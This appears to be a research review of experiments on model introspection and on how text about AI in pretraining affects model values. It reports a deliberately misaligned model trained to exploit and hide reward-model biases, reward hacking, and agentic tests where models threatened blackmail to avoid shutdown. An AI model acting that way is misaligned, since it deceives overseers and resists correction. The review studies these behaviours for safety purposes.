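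## Can introspection reveal what training did to a model?

Van Adrichem and colleagues learned why a small OLMo 2 model gives 2023 as the current year by shifting the years in its fine-tuning conversations and training it again. Asking the model would take much less work. But a model's training data includes a great deal of text about how developers train language models, so the model could produce a plausible explanation from that text alone. Its answer would be better evidence if it came from introspection, meaning knowledge of its own states or dispositions that comes from those states and not from its input or from text about models. Even people often make up explanations of their own behaviour, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson found in 1977 (cited in Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026, *Can LLMs Introspect?*).

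Self-knowledge can concern a present state, a standing disposition or the cause of that disposition, and each needs a different check.

| What the model would know | Example | How researchers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Its present state | The concept of bread is active | Put the concept there themselves |
| A standing disposition | It tends to choose the riskier of two bets | Offer it many bets |
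| The cause of that disposition | It learned this from examples of gambling | Train a copy without those examples |

A model can know that it has a skew without knowing where the skew came from. For example, a model that knew it overestimates deaths from terrorism could warn users about that topic. If it also knew that the error came from news coverage, it could be suspicious of its beliefs about plane crashes too.

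### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models know anything about their dispositions that an outsider can't learn from examples. They gave a model a prompt, such as the start of a sentence from Wikipedia, and recorded how it continued. In a separate conversation, they showed it the same prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter. They also asked whether it would give an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

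Before any training on this task, models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The model could have made that improvement without introspection, by learning from the examples how it tends to answer. To test this, the team trained a second model on the same examples. If they contained all the useful information, the second model should have predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself, or better if it was more capable. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4% to 36.6%.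 More examples wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000.

The team then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which involved predicting its own behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its self-knowledge had therefore partly updated to reflect the training. But the researchers asked the model only what it would now answer, not what had changed or why.

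Binder and colleagues suspect that the models succeed by self-simulation. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" may work out internally that it would say "Fuji", then report the "u". This would explain why models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. A model can't compose a whole review internally before producing its first word. Training models in self-prediction also didn't consistently improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

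Self-simulation is a poor way to find a skew. A model that overestimates deaths from terrorism would correctly predict its own inflated answer, but the simulation wouldn't show that the number was inflated. In the experiment closest to a test of bias, models predicted whether they would change an answer when a user questioned it, for example by asking "Are you sure?" GPT-4o, which had seen examples of Llama's behavior, predicted Llama's responses at least as well as Llama did (76.5% correct versus 74.5%).

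*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models can have privileged access to their own behaviour without any training in self-prediction. Its benchmark is designed to prevent a model from succeeding by inferring its behaviour as an outside observer could, or by simulating it in writing. The ability didn't transfer easily between tasks, so success at predicting a word is weak evidence that a model could describe a more complicated tendency of its own.

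### Injecting a concept

Self-prediction tests compare a model's report with its behaviour. Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, compared reports with an internal state that the experimenter had set. The method is called concept injection, and for the concept of bread it works like this:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations just before it starts to answer.
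2. Subtract the average activations for many other words. What remains is a vector that represents the concept.
3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its activations, then ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. Add the vector to the activations at one layer while the model processes the question and answers it.

In symbols,

v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

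new activation = old activation + α × v(bread)

where α sets the strength of the injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already started talking about bread could notice this from its own words.

With injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make Claude more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply pushing it towards agreement. But when the prompt asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, Claude appeared to recognise an injection in just 2 of 50 trials.

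Models may also invent details. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Claude correctly connected it with shouting but also called it overly intense, which nobody could verify.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether a model knows what caused its output. The experimenter showed Claude an unrelated sentence, prefilled "bread" as its response, and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident, but was more likely to accept the word as its own when the experimenter had injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations. It was apparently checking an earlier internal state, which is a real form of self-knowledge. In the published examples, however, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, when the true cause was the injection.

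Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar ability in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked about it in the second, so the model had to rely on what remained in its cache of earlier results. They measured the probability of "yes" instead of sampling answers.

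| Prompt | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the experiment | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Also includes a document on introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document explained how a model's earlier internal states can affect its later ones, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This accurate information greatly increased detection, but other results cast doubt on whether its accuracy was the reason. The team also measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates with and without an injection, so that chance is 50%. With the document, the model scored 70% when truthfully told that researchers had altered its activations, and 84% when falsely told that they had fine-tuned its weights. It also scored 84% when given meaningless filler text and a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered the score from 75%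 to 38%.

The result with the false description is a reason for caution when asking a model about its training. Nobody had fine-tuned Qwen towards the concept, but it often reported such fine-tuning when the prompt supplied that explanation. The prompt mentioned no other explanation, so the model wasn't choosing between causes. Its report did depend on a change in its state, but the explanation came from the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues infer that the model can't determine exactly what they did to it.

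Models may detect more than they report. In Qwen, the probability of "yes" approached 100% a few layers before the end, then fell sharply in the last two or three, possibly because post-training teaches models to deny having internal states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues, which found that removing the internal directions behind refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The paper also found that detection was strongest when models acted as the post-trained assistant, so post-training may both bring out the ability and partly suppress it.

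### Introspection, or a sense that something is odd?

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The dependence must be internal, so the model can't just read its own output. The model must also represent the state as its own before putting it into words. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence for this last criterion.

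Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that nobody could work out the report from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the model uses a representation about another of its representations. Ordinary processing, such as using internal states to judge whether a film review is positive, doesn't meet the second condition. Reporting tampering correctly wouldn't be enough either, because a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value passed a threshold, without representing that value as a state of its own.

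Singh and colleagues first examined work by Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model. After seeing some examples, the model could predict which group a new sentence belonged to. It may not have needed access to its activations to do this, even though they defined the groups. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them, and these did as well as the model or better. When they instead based the groups on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to whether the conduct was wrong, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group.

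The second test, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, is more relevant to provenance. Models had to predict how strongly their own knowledge, or a false claim in the prompt, would influence them, choosing one of three levels for each. The classifier received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no indication that they came from a false claim about a capital city.

| | Strength of own knowledge | Strength of the false claim |
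|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 54% |
| Classifier for Llama | 50% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier for Gemma | 57% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that both the models and the classifiers rely on cues such as how common a name is. The results show that a model can pass these tests without privileged access, but they don't show that models lack such access.

Concept injection avoids this problem because the words in the prompt stay the same. But every injection puts the model into an unusual state, so a model that reports an injection may have noticed only that something is odd. To test for this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. A model that specifically detects tampering shouldn't report an injection in these trials.

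Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's original pattern, but they also often reported an injection when researchers had changed only the prompt. That mistake is understandable, since the models could answer only whether there had been an injection. When the team added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original pattern but failed when it had three options.

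Singh and colleagues don't think introspection requires knowing a state's source, since a system could monitor what it is thinking without knowing why. For correcting a skew, however, the source is the important part. A model that can't tell whether a state came from an instruction in its prompt or a change to its activations has failed a much easier version of the problem than identifying which documents shaped it in training.

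These open models are well behind the best models of late 2026, and Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Claude. Lindsey asked Claude to repeat a sentence and to report a thought injected while it read that sentence. Claude often did both, so it wasn't simply mistaking the thought for text. But the test didn't require Claude to say whether the thought came from the prompt or from tampering.

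Another objection is that an injection may just make a model less certain, which would raise a very low probability of "yes" on any question. *Introspection or entropy?* tested this in open models by comparing introspective questions with unrelated factual ones, and concludes that the models don't meet its conditions for introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' controls gave mixed results. Injection hardly affected questions with obvious answers, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest rise on the introspective question in that comparison was 39.1 points, though under several prompts the probability shifted more on the confusing questions.

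In reply to Singh and colleagues, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they claim only that the model can report an intervention, not that it has second-order monitoring. They haven't tested whether their model can tell an injection from an altered prompt. But they point out that failure with one prompt is weak evidence of inability. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, but in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' setup, the same model's balanced accuracy was 55% with no document and 79% to 94% with any of the documents they tried, including irrelevant ones. The two teams therefore disagree less than it might seem, since Singh and colleagues conclude only that the evidence is insufficient.

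In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (December 2026) repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results other explanations could account for. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that complicating factors produce much of the appearance of introspection. For example, many models deny having mental states because of how they identify themselves as AIs. The strongest candidates for real introspection are closed models that outsiders can't inject concepts into, so Shiller argues that researchers with access must show that those models are different. That seems fair, since much simpler explanations account for similar results in open models.

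### Describing a tendency learned in fine-tuning

A skew from training is permanent, unlike an injected concept, which lasts only a few sentences. Research on behavioural self-awareness tests whether a model can describe a tendency it learned from examples that didn't describe that tendency. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built on three experiments by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned one model to prefer risky bets, another to write insecure code, and others to get a user to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". They then asked the models about themselves, for example whether they preferred risk or safety.

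The team wanted to find the smallest change that would produce accurate descriptions. They kept the original weights W of one layer fixed and trained only a column of numbers b and a row of numbers a:

output = Wx + c × b(a·x)

Here x is the layer's input and c is a constant. The added part always points in direction b, and only its strength depends on the input. The team also tried adding a single vector to the activations of a model with unchanged weights. The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the tendency, using the best layer for the small change.

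| | Risky bets | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger change to every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Smallest change, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Added vector only | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

These models described their tendencies correctly, but they may not have examined them. A push towards the concept of risk could make a model both choose riskier bets and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The results also give little evidence of a general ability to introspect. The vectors for risky bets and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and using one in place of the other produced correct descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may be adopting separate personas for each setting.

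In one question, the team told the model that researchers had fine-tuned it to behave in a particular way when choosing between lotteries, and asked which way. A model steered by the added vector answered the questions about risk correctly every time, although its weights had never been fine-tuned. As with Qwen's reports of fine-tuning, the model identified the direction of the change, but the idea that it had been fine-tuned came from the question.

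Simple words such as "risk" also don't show that a model knows how strong its tendency is. Singh and colleagues describe a better-controlled experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 invented people. Each person weighed five features of options such as flats or holidays, using weights the researchers had picked at random. The training data contained only the choices. When the models were asked for the weights in a separate conversation, their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights actually driving their choices. Models without the fine-tuning couldn't guess the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01.

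A second round of fine-tuning, on examples of accurate self-reports, raised the correlations to about 0.75 for other invented people. It also improved reports about preferences the models already had, in areas that neither round of training covered. This improvement is the best evidence here that a model could report both the direction and the relative size of a tendency from its original training. But the models may have been recalling facts about themselves stored during fine-tuning, rather than observing how they make decisions. And even a perfect report of how heavily a model weighs price wouldn't show whether that weight is too high, or what made it so.

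### From the tendency to the data

None of these experiments shows a model identifying the data that caused a tendency. They test whether a model can report which answer it would give, which concept is active, or what tendencies it has. None of the questions that Bozoukov and colleagues list is about the training examples. Models can learn to cite training documents for facts, which may each come from a single document, but a tendency usually comes from many.

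Identifying a model's tendency also gives little evidence of what training caused it. Developers could make a model prefer risky bets by training it on risky choices or on stories that admire gamblers, or by rewarding bold answers. If two of these methods produced exactly the same weights, introspection could not tell them apart. Different data probably leave somewhat different weights, so a trace of the origin may exist. But the success of the single added vector suggests that a model can have a tendency and describe it without using any such trace.

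Researchers could test whether introspection reveals training data by giving several copies of a model the same tendency through different data, then asking each copy to pick its own data from a list. The copies' behaviour would need to match closely, and one copy should have an added vector instead of new training. Researchers should also show an outside model examples of each copy's behaviour, as in Binder and colleagues' experiments, and ask it to pick that copy's data. If the copies identified their data better than the outside model did, they would be using information that their behaviour doesn't reveal.

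Current models lack much simpler knowledge about their origins. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally supplies the name. They recognised their family but not their version. They also judged their own abilities poorly. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of how they would score on a capability index. Letting models use the web and test themselves with code hardly changed their answers.

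Variengien describes these as quick experimental results, and suggests that models may learn what they are like more from text about older models than from their own behaviour in training. If so, out-of-date text skews what they learn about themselves, and a model asked how training shaped it might describe how training shaped its predecessors.

### Reading activations from outside

Researchers can avoid depending on a model's own account by translating its activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, V, receives an activation h and writes a description. The other, R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

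error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the description must preserve information about the activation. Nothing in this formula requires the text to be true or readable. The team therefore first trained V to write summaries of text, and limited how far later training could move it from that style. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The method helped trace one tendency to its training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on Russian as the user's first language before the conversation contained any plausible sign of it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty fine-tuning examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the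 data. Retraining without those examples would conclusively test whether they caused the behavior.

The team studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that developers had deliberately misaligned, so the correct answer was known. Its pretraining included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training. Later training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The team asked an AI agent to find the root cause of the misalignment. When the agent had the descriptions and could talk to the model, it could succeed without seeing any of the training data. Some of the descriptions named the Oxford study.

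This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a model identifying the source of its own tendency. V began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the same memory of the invented documents and may have drawn on that memory. The descriptions also contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details such as names and quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring words. They could measure this only for claims about the text the model was reading, because nobody can directly check a claim about what the model was thinking.

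The Oxford documents also made the task easier than it would be for most skews, because they described the same biases that the model later exploited. News reports about terrorism don't usually include a warning that they will make readers overestimate how common it is. The descriptions might show that a model's estimate draws on the idea of news coverage, but an investigator would still need the training data to find out whether that coverage caused the error.

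## Do skews in pretraining text shape a model's values?

To test how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, researchers have recently changed that text and trained again. The text is skewed towards AIs that deceive people or seize power. Stories tend to feature such AIs because one that quietly does its job provides little drama, and the research literature on AI risk describes the same behaviour at length. A base model may learn from this text that "an AI assistant" is a character who betrays its developers, and it may behave that way when developers later tell it that it is an AI assistant.

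Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this hypothesis in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* (2025). Misaligned behaviour goes against what developers and users want, such as lying to them or resisting shutdown. Unlike the other skews, this one can be self-fulfilling, because a model that expects AI assistants to deceive people can make this true by deceiving people. A model's mistaken belief that most bananas are green doesn't change the colour of any banana.

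Some readers objected that a capable AI would work out deception for itself, even if developers removed every mention of it from the training text. Turner replied that the worry is what a model tends to do, and that a model can know about deception without being inclined to deceive. Turner also added a note that the place to intervene is AI training, and that pessimists about AI should keep sharing their opinions.

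Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had already trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, or get a high score by cheating at the task. The documents contained no examples of cheating, but training on them could make models cheat more or less often. Turner wanted to know whether the effect would remain strong if such text were only a small part of an ordinary pretraining mix.

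### Four versions of one model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran that experiment. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text. Another 50 billion tokens of midtraining followed, a shorter stage with better data, which here included many multiple-choice questions. The models differed in what they saw about AI:

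- The first trained on ordinary web text.
- The second trained on the same text after a keyword filter had removed about 9% of it. The filter caught any page that mentioned OpenAI or HAL 9000, for example, and any page that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills".
- The third trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI does something misaligned.
- The fourth trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a similar temptation and behaves well.

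To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. Of the questions, 2,671 were based on articles and podcasts. For each of these, other language models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, such as news reports, research papers and film summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no documents written for them.

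The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, first as a base model and then after post-training, when the prompt told it that it was an AI assistant.

| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
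| Misaligned stories added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned stories added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Tice and colleagues use "alignment prior" to mean the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model predicts for a character such as "an AI assistant". The aligned stories shifted this prior far more than anything else, including filtering. The team suggests this is because the filtered model's training data had no examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas many of the aligned stories show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

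The misaligned stories had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the held-out ones, but the effect depended heavily on when the team added them. When the team added such stories only in midtraining, the base model chose the misaligned action on 67% of the matched questions and 60% of the held-out ones. When it added them in a final billion tokens of extra training, half of which were stories, the rates were 73% and 68%. Aligned stories also had the largest effect at the end, bringing the base model's rate of misaligned choices below 1%.

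Random answers would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text is hard to interpret. It could mean that the model often predicts AIs will behave badly, or that it often doesn't follow the question. The ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. Because every question appeared in both orders, this bias pulls the score towards 50%, which may explain part of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models. Neither guessing nor position bias can explain rates as far from 50% as 73% and 9%. There is therefore strong evidence that concentrated, targeted stories can change a base model's choices, but weaker evidence that ordinary web text makes models worse.

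### What survived post-training

The team then gave all four models the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. On the matched questions, the gap between the ordinary model and the one with aligned stories narrowed from 36 percentage points to 29. When the team instead prompted for a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, the ordinary model scored 34% and the model with aligned stories scored 9%.

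The model trained on misaligned stories throughout ended up with a better score than the ordinary model, 27% compared with 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which post-training can counteract. That would resemble Schick and colleagues' finding that their most biased model was also the best at correcting itself. But the score of Tice and colleagues' model had already begun to fall during midtraining, while it was still being trained on misaligned stories, and nobody has explained why. Models that trained on the stories only in midtraining or afterwards scored about 47% after post-training, worse than the ordinary model.

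The results with different prompts test Turner's idea more directly. Telling the post-trained ordinary model that it was an AI assistant raised its rate of misaligned choices from 35% to 41%. The same sentence made almost no difference to the filtered model, which had seen little text about AI. This is the expected result if web text had given the words "AI assistant" bad associations. However, the sentence lowered the rate in all three ordinary open models the team also tested, Llama 2, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

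The two OLMo models also scored 13% and 14% on the matched questions with that prompt, about the same as the model trained on aligned stories, though nobody had added such stories to their pretraining. They differ from the experimental models in other ways, including a fuller post-training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stories. But it shows that developers can reach a low score on this test without adding them.

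Adding aligned stories modestly lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability, from 49% to 45% when the stories ran throughout training and to 47% when they came late. With stories throughout, knowledge of academic subjects hardly changed, but accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%. Each model cost about $35,000 to train and the team trained only one of each, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

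The effects of post-training may also fade. According to Tice and colleagues, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that language models resist later training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. They also found that this effect, called elasticity, grows with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data. If so, further training on something harmless might bring the old tendencies back. Tice and colleagues tested this by training their models further on about 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. All the models stayed close to where post-training had left them, including the one trained on misaligned stories, which could have reverted the furthest because post-training had taken it well below its base rate.

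A different kind of fine-tuning made all four models broadly misaligned, whichever pretraining text they had seen. The team trained them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sport. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can cause broad misalignment. For example, a model that had learned from aligned stories recommended absolute censorship after this fine-tuning when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

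### Do the questions measure values?

The synthetic documents were based on the test questions, so the model trained on aligned stories could have learned only what to answer in particular situations. Results on the held-out questions address the simplest version of this objection, since no document described the situations in those questions and the misaligned rate still fell from 40% to 6%.

They don't deal with a broader version, in which a model could do well on both sets of questions by learning that the right answer to a two-option question about an AI is the one where the AI defers to humans. A single model wrote both sets, in the same format and about the same concerns, such as deception and the pursuit of power. Tests less similar to the stories found much smaller effects. On a personality questionnaire, the aligned stories reduced some unpleasant traits in the base model, but post-training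 removed most of the differences between models, and broader traits such as agreeableness barely changed.

Less targeted stories also did little. In one variation, the team rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind and steadfast AI. Huckleberry Finn, for example, had an AI companion. This mix had far less effect than the synthetic documents, perhaps because most of each novel was still about other things, or perhaps because a model this small can't generalize from an AI character's behavior in a novel to a very different situation, such as being asked to sabotage its successor.

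The test also measured only which answer a model picked, not how it would act. A 6.9-billion-parameter model can't carry out a long task with tools, so the team couldn't check whether a model that picks the honest option would stay honest when a lie would help it finish a task. Answers to direct questions can be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, as with models that pass explicit bias tests but still show implicit stereotypes.

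### Larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) addresses both the size of the models and the gap between answers and actions. The company started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. It trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, another on as many tokens of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

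On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on the held-out questions. In ordinary conversations, the models trained on either kind of document behaved as well as the untreated model or better. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on *misaligned* documents did best. In tests of behavior as an agent, such as whether a model would secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three models were about equal on average.

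This result mostly fails to support the idea that models imitate the AIs they read about. If they did, the two sets of documents should have pushed in opposite directions. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more salient, so the model learns good behaviour more easily later. That would also fit the odd result in the smaller models. The experiment used far fewer documents, and only in midtraining, so it doesn't rule out an effect from a whole pretraining corpus.

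In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how easily later training can override what a model has learned from documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships, and trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about the clerks. In one version the clerks follow a charter that shares out work fairly, and in the other they choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice, so these examples couldn't show which motive was right.

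Where the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the motive from its documents at least 90% of the time. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew, the model trained on the charter followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens about it. The model still described the charter correctly and expressed a preference for following rules over making money, so an interview would not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

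That result counts against using documents as the main defence against misaligned behaviour, but it is also somewhat reassuring about the skew in ordinary text. If a few contrary examples can erase a good motive, a few might erase a bad one. The catch is that developers must know which examples to include. The charter had seven rules, and when fine-tuning demonstrated only five of them, the largest model applied the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the charter. So the documents did make a difference where fine-tuning had nothing to say, though not a dependable one. (Most of these experiments ran only once, and assigning crews to ships is a long way from a moral dilemma.)

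Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on aligned behaviour consistent with those documents. This reduced misaligned actions more than fine-tuning alone, whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000.

### Blackmail and science fiction

A well-known case of misbehaviour may have come from a gap of this kind. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies each acted as an agent with access to a firm's email. The agent learned that an engineer who was about to shut it down was having an affair, and models often threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations: that Anthropic's safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, that training in other skills had caused it, or that safety training hadn't covered such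 situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use, and reinforcement learning probably wasn't the cause, since it made the behaviour rarer in their experiments. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the model that Claude behaves well, without much changing how it expected other AIs to behave.

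The researchers then tried to change that picture by training a model on invented stories about admirable AIs, none of them about blackmail, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents about principles lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. This doesn't contradict Baines and colleagues, because the reinforcement learning pushed the model in the same direction as the documents.

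It is less clear that science fiction was to blame. Kutasov and colleagues say the model "most likely" learned its expectations there. In a public statement quoted in Gulf News's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traces the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". But good stories could reduce the blackmail whatever caused it, and the model could have learned blackmail from novels and news reports in which desperate people use it. Settling the matter would require pretraining again without the stories about dangerous AI and running the same test. Tice and colleagues pretrained models without such stories, but the models were too small for the test. Turner, in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical".

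Post-training could also fix most of the problem without any stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged across three such tests. Fine-tuning it on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations only lowered this to 15%. Fine-tuning it on three million tokens of conversations in which an AI gave thoughtful advice to people with ethical dilemmas lowered it to about 1%.

### Beliefs that no sentence states

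All these documents describe how AIs behave, so a filter could find them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, show that a model can also pick up a belief that its training text rarely states. They started from Aaron Beck's theory in clinical psychology that people's core beliefs about themselves shape what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try. They fine-tuned ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on reactions that expressed one of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word that named the belief.

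The team then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. On kinds of question the training hadn't covered, such as why something had happened or how to cope with it, the models chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from about 17%. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect. The models usually favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone, so they weren't just becoming gloomier or more cheerful. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable".

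When the researchers presented the reactions as the thoughts of someone called Sam, the shift in the three models they tested was about three-quarters or more of its size when the reactions were the model's own. The models' judgements of themselves changed along with their judgements of Sam. This makes it more plausible that text about other characters can affect how a model behaves, as Turner's hypothesis requires.

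Pretraining is much messier, though. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned finished assistants on a small dataset that expressed a single belief. The effect became less specific when they mixed in reactions expressing a second belief. Web text expresses a wide range of beliefs that people hold about themselves, and it describes helpful robots as well as murderous ones. We don't know how far these influences cancel out in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

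The trained belief also affected whether models gave answers they were able to give. The researchers compared versions of three models trained to seem incapable with versions trained to seem capable. Both got about the same number of factual questions right when they had to answer. When they could say "I don't know" instead, the "incapable" versions did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer. A model that declines a question about an obscure village may therefore have been trained on too little text about it, or may have learned from unrelated text to play a self-doubting character.

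## Could a model correct values it learned from skewed data?

Suppose a model tends to advise adults to put their own ambitions ahead of their parents' wishes, mainly because most of the advice in its training text comes from Americans. An optimist might expect a capable model to fix this for itself, in four steps:

1. The model learns that the value came from skewed text.
2. It concludes that the value is unreliable.
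3. It finds a better standard.
4. It changes its behaviour to fit that standard.

A model probably can't learn a value's origin by introspection, since no experiment so far has shown a model identifying the data behind one of its own tendencies that way. But it may not need introspection, because researchers could trace the value and tell the model, or the model could read about who writes the web and infer the origin. The other three steps are harder to replace.

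### When does an origin undermine a value?

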